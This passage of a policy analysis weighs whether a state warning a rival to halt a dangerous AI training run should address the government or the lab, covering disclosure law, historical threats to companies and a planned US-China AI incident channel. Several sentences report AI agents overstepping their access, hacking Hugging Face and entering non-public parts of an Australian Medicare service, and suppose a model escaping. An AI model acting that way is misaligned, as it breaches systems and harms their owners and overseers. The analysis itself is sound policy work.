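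The fastest ways to speed up require no new chips. A lab can move existing chips from serving paying customers to the training run, cut its safety tests short, or ask staff to work through the holidays. It could start any of these within days, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. An American lab has more room to reallocate chips than a Chinese one if, as Bessent implies, Chinese labs are shorter on good chips. Cutting safety tests short would also raise the risk of the accident that the sender may fear.

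So a lab can hurry a run in the data centre it already has, or hide a later run in one it has yet to build, but it would struggle to do both before the envoy's deadline. The cost of 5 for hiding in the worked example is therefore too low for a government with only a few weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder if dangerous systems come to need fewer chips, which would lower that cost. In the meantime, a government determined to finish might do best to stop the run the envoy named and start work on a site the sender doesn't know about.

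## Whether to warn the government or the lab

The envoy in the opening scene spoke to a national security adviser, who cannot switch off a training run. Someone at the lab has to do that, so a sender could write to the lab's chief executive instead of the government, or warn both.

| What the sender needs | Government | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop the work | Strong in China, uncertain in the United States | Immediate, if its government doesn't object |
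| Understanding of the technical claim | Depends on which officials get the message | Good, but the lab has reasons to deny a danger |
| Promises in return | Can offer restraint, inspections or a matching pause | Can speak only for its own projects |
| Secrecy | Few people need to know, though officials leak | Staff and lawyers will know, and the law may require disclosure |
| A fair reading | Likely to see a move by a rival state | Likely to see a break-in, extortion or a hoax |

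### Who can stop the work

An American lab can stop quickly when it wants to. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

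OpenAI had its own reasons for these pauses. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited an incident in which the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also cited early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that the company had slowed development before and would do so again (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

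A lab with this history could obey a foreign warning and call the halt another safety pause. But the sender would have trouble telling whether its warning had worked. The lab could also probably restart quickly, since it can stop within a minute. The September pause lasted 11 days, far too short to satisfy a government that wants a project ended.

Washington has no comparable switch. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported in December 2026 that three proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes American regulation as light and notes that companies share models with the government only voluntarily. In September, Trump summed it up as "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.

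A president could still put pressure on a lab, because labs want federal contracts and fear federal investigations. The president might also try to use emergency powers, but the lab might challenge that in court. If China gave the US government a week to stop a training run, the president could agree to the demand and still be in a legal dispute with the lab when the deadline passed.

Most leading Chinese labs are private companies too, but Beijing has more ways to give them orders. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The government's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* let regulators suspend a service that breaks the rules. These measures exempt research on services that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they wouldn't cover a secret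 training run.

But Beijing has acted against powerful technology companies at short notice. In November 2020 regulators forced Ant Group, a financial company linked to Alibaba, to suspend a huge share sale two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company listed its shares in New York. Chinese leaders wanted to restrain both companies. They could presumably stop an AI lab just as fast, but they would be less willing to if they thought the country's security depended on the lab.

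An American sender that wants a Chinese lab to stop should approach Beijing, because a Chinese executive could hardly obey a foreign government without Beijing's permission. A Chinese sender has a harder choice, because the American lab can stop the run but the American government might not be able to force it to.

### Who can judge the technical claim

Suppose the envoy says that a new training method will produce a model its developers can't control. The lab's researchers could start testing that claim the same afternoon. The adviser would have to ask an expert, and the people who know most about the method work for the lab.

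Labs also learn about their own accidents first. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Australian magazine Information Age reported that Australia's government did not learn of the breach until September. Al-Sayed adds that some recent hacking incidents became known only because companies reported them.

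If the model had entered a Chinese network and Beijing had noticed, a Chinese envoy might have complained to Washington about an incident the White House had never heard of. The adviser would have had to call OpenAI before replying. But the lab would be judging a claim about its own work, with a great deal of money at stake. Al-Sayed finds little independent government testing that could check its answer.

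Even a government with good experts may not include them in the talks. At the first US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, and the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US administration.

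The two governments also disagreed about the purpose of the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated them mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. A detailed technical warning from Washington could therefore have reached diplomats who were mostly interested in what it meant for the next summit.

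In September 2026, China and the United States held a new AI dialogue as part of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). If a demand to stop a training run arrived through that dialogue, the people receiving it would have spent the week discussing tariffs and might well take it for an opening bid in a trade negotiation.

### Who can offer something in return

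A government can bargain over much more than one training run. It can offer inspections, a matching pause or concessions on trade, and it can ask for the same from the sender. It can also retaliate, which gives the sender a reason to keep its promise not to attack, whereas a lab that stopped and was then sabotaged could do little in response.

A lab cannot promise that its competitors will stop. Suppose three American labs could each finish a dangerous system within a year, and each has a 0.5 chance of obeying a direct warning. If they decide independently, the chance that all three stop is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13. Now suppose the sender instead warns the US government, which has a 0.3 chance of agreeing and, if it agrees, a 0.7 chance of getting all three labs to comply. The chance that all three stop is then 0.21. These numbers are invented, and in reality each lab would watch what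 the others did. But the example shows why a government may be the better recipient even if it is less likely to agree than any one lab and might fail to make its companies comply.

American law also discourages labs from conducting their own diplomacy. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids unauthorized citizens from negotiating with a foreign government over its disputes with the United States. Prosecutors have used it to indict only two people, in 1803 and 1852, and convicted neither. A lab's lawyers would probably mention it anyway, and advise the chief executive to call the government before answering a warning.

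The best recipient also depends on what the sender fears. If the sender thinks one experiment could cause an accident, the lab can change or drop the experiment without any negotiation over the balance of power. If the sender fears that the rival country will use a successful AI to dominate it, the lab can offer very little reassurance, because the government would decide how to use the AI.

### Who will leak, and who must disclose

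Secrecy gets harder as more people learn of the warning. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of leaking it within a week, five people give about a 10% chance of a leak and 40 people about a 55% chance. A head of government might tell only five advisers for the first few days, but a lab would have to involve directors, lawyers and security staff, and everyone working on the run would notice if it stopped.

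Governments leak too, as the newspaper story about India's test preparations showed in 1995. But only the lab may have to publish something.

American securities law does not require a listed company to announce everything investors would like to know. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court wrote that silence is not misleading unless a company has a duty to disclose. A company could therefore often keep quiet about a foreign threat, although executives who knew of it could not lawfully trade on the information if it was material. A company about to sell shares to the public for the first time has less room for silence, because its prospectus must describe the main risks to investors.

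If the warning reveals a break-in, a listed company may have to report it. Rules adopted in 2023 by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, require such companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A threat alone is not an incident, but an envoy who quotes from an internal document may have shown the company that somebody has been reading its files.

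The attorney general can delay such a report if publishing it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. To get that delay, the company would have to tell the government what had happened. If a sender writes only to a publicly listed American lab in the hope of keeping the US government out of it, securities law could still bring the government in within a week.

Disclosure law also limits the excuses a lab can give. Taiwan's leaders could explain the 1977 suspension of their reactor as routine maintenance, but a listed company that told investors it had stopped a training run for maintenance could face lawsuits if the real reason was a threat. It would do better to give no reason. Unlisted labs have fewer disclosure duties, though their contracts with investors and cloud providers may impose others.

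California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but a foreign demand to stop work isn't one of them.

A Chinese lab would have strong reasons to tell its own government immediately and to tell nobody else. Beijing could treat the warning as a state secret, and then even a company with foreign shareholders would have trouble explaining why it had stopped the project.

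### States that threatened companies

A lab's chief executive who receives the letter has to decide whether it is genuine. A government adviser can call the sender's embassy, but a lab has no established way to check, and anyone can claim to write for a foreign government. The lab's security team will probably suspect a hoax, an extortion attempt or a hacker, and if the letter contains inside knowledge, the team will start looking for a spy. No such letter to an AI lab is publicly known, but states have made other demands of foreign companies.

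In September 2021, shortly before Russia's parliamentary elections, Russian agents went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow. They gave her 24 hours to have an opposition voting app taken down or go to prison, as *The Washington Post* reported the following March. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, and the agents found her there. Google and Apple both removed the app.

This is close to a private warning, since it had a demand, a deadline and a penalty, and it worked within days. But Russia could arrest the person it was threatening, and removing an app from a store in one country did Google little harm. Beijing has much less leverage over the leading American labs, whose main project would be at stake. It could threaten researchers' relatives in China, but Washington would treat that as an attack on people living in the United States and probably wouldn't advise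 the lab to comply.

Sony Pictures' experience in 2014 shows how a government may react when a company gives in to threats. Hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea had broken into the studio's network. In December they threatened violence against cinemas showing *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. Large cinema chains dropped the film, and Sony cancelled its release. Two days later President Obama called the decision a mistake and said, "I wish they had spoken to me first." Sony then released the film online, and the United States imposed new sanctions on North Korea, which denied responsibility.

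The threat to cinemas was public, which gave Obama a reason to answer it in public. Even so, if a lab quietly obeyed a foreign demand to stop work and the White House found out a month later, the president might order the lab to resume the work just to show that foreign governments don't give orders to American companies. The sender would then face a larger dispute, which it had tried to prevent by avoiding the government.

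In November 2026, Iran threatened to attack US-owned data centres in the Gulf unless the United States held off air strikes. Companies owned the data centres, but only the White House could meet the demand. Warning the companies directly would have achieved little unless they could persuade the president.

### The complaints about distillation

The closest real example of one government complaining to another about its AI labs concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American officials say Chinese companies have used it to copy American models. Reuters reported in November 2026 that when the subject came up in talks that July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

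On 8 September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, publicly accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns". The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

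In private, Chinese officials argued about whether the practice was acceptable, which at least gave the Americans something to discuss, but in public Beijing rejected the charge altogether. The difference fits the usual argument for warning privately, but it is weak evidence. The July account comes from press reports of closed talks, and the September accusation of "malicious campaigns" was also harsher, which made it harder to answer with a discussion of standard techniques.

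Washington complained to Beijing, although companies had done the distilling. This makes sense if Washington believed that the Chinese government knew about the distilling and could stop it. If Beijing did not know, it would have first learned of the accusations from the complaint and would have had to ask the companies whether they were true.

The episode is also a mild precedent for what might follow a failed private warning. Washington publicly named the six firms about two months after the July talks. A Chinese official who receives a private American demand about a training run may therefore expect Washington to publish it if Beijing refuses, and may start preparing a denial before the envoy leaves. But the accusations did not end cooperation. Less than three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

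### The incident channel

Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. He described it as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The proposal left out chip controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). By 26 September both governments had confirmed the agreement, along with plans to strengthen crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

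Bessent later said the wider AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention testing.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting amid new friction over AI chips. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Afterwards Bessent stressed the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes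 noted that public statements left out who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident and what either side should do after an alert. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks included those details. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

The lack of a threshold matters because an accident can look like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical failure for a deliberate act. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina shares this worry about malfunctioning AI systems and recommends narrow cooperation where both countries clearly share a risk.

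Bessent describes the channel as a way for either government to tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. A private warning demanding an end to a project would reverse that purpose, because the sender would be complaining about the other side's model. If Washington reported that an American model had escaped and Beijing used the same line to demand an end to the project, Washington would have a good reason not to report the next escape.

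American labs might also become more secretive. The US government depends largely on what labs volunteer. A lab that thought its report would be used as evidence for a Chinese demand might keep it short or delay it. Lim and Kok cite the lack of private-sector involvement as a weakness of the proposal. It would be a serious weakness here because the labs would supply the facts but have no say in how Beijing used them.

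The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a more encouraging example. During the Middle East war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were heading towards the *Liberty*, a US Navy ship that Israeli forces had attacked. He wanted to make sure Moscow didn't misread the flight. Two days later Kosygin, the Soviet premier, used the hotline to say that the Soviet Union would take action, possibly military, unless Israel stopped fighting. The US State Department has published both messages in its *Foreign Relations of the United States* series. Despite the threat, the two countries used the hotline again in later crises.

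But the hotline linked heads of government, who could answer a threat as well as an alert. The planned AI channel seems closer to the nuclear risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. These are staffed around the clock and, as Al-Sayed explains, exchange short formatted notices about arms control. A duty officer who expects a form about a malfunctioning model can only pass an ultimatum to superiors. The governments that use those centres control the weapons they report on, but companies control most AI models.

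The sender would do better to deliver its demand through an envoy, or perhaps through the planned military contacts if it has a military consequence in mind. It could then keep the incident channel for facts that prevent accidents. If the lab's power failed the day after the warning, the sender could use the channel to deny any involvement. The recipient might not believe the denial, but would be more likely to if nobody had ever used the channel for threats.

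Any deadline should also allow for slow communication. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, as Lim and Kok recall. A sender that gives 48 hours and hears nothing cannot be sure that anyone with authority has read the message.

### Telling both

A sender could get the advantages of each choice by warning both the government and the lab. The government would hear the demand and consider a bargain, while the lab checked the technical claim and prepared to stop. Neither would have to rely entirely on the other's account of what the sender wanted. If the government heard of the warning only from its lab, it might suspect the lab of exaggerating the threat to get money or protection, and a lab that heard of it only from the government might think officials wanted more control over it.

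If the sender warns both the government and the lab, they may interpret the same words differently. An engineer may take "stop the run" to mean saving the model and pausing until somebody fixes the problem, while a head of government may think it means giving up the project for good. The lab might then pause that night, believing that it has complied, while its government angrily refuses the demand. The sender, seeing the lab's activity fall despite the refusal, might conclude that the lab was moving the work somewhere else.

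Sending separate envoys to the government and the lab makes the warning easier to misread. Suppose a diplomat tells the government that refusal will have "grave consequences", while a scientist from the sender's side gives the lab a polite technical paper about the risks of its method. When a government adviser calls the lab, its staff say that the sender seems friendly and open to discussion. The adviser may conclude that the diplomat was bluffing. Or the government may decide that the sender is trying to turn the lab against it, and forbid the lab to reply.

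The sender could reduce the risk by giving both the same written text and telling each that the other has it. The text should define "stop" and name one person to contact with questions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommends designated contacts and emergency procedures for AI incidents because they help governments establish facts and intentions early (Lim and Kok), and they would help with a warning too. The government should receive the text first, even if only by a few hours, because officials who learn from a company that a foreign power has been giving it orders will probably be too angry to read the technical part carefully.

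If the warning concerns an American lab, the sender could ask Washington to pass on the technical part of the warning, then contact the lab directly if nothing happened. A Chinese sender would probably find this worth trying, since Washington might agree with the demand but still need the lab's help to meet it.

An American sender has less reason to contact a Chinese lab. The lab's staff could come under suspicion just for receiving the message, and Beijing would suspect Washington of trying to find out how the lab worked. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, gave some grounds for that suspicion in July when she argued that talks on AI help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Washington would do better to give the technical evidence to Beijing and let Chinese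 officials choose which of the lab's scientists see it.
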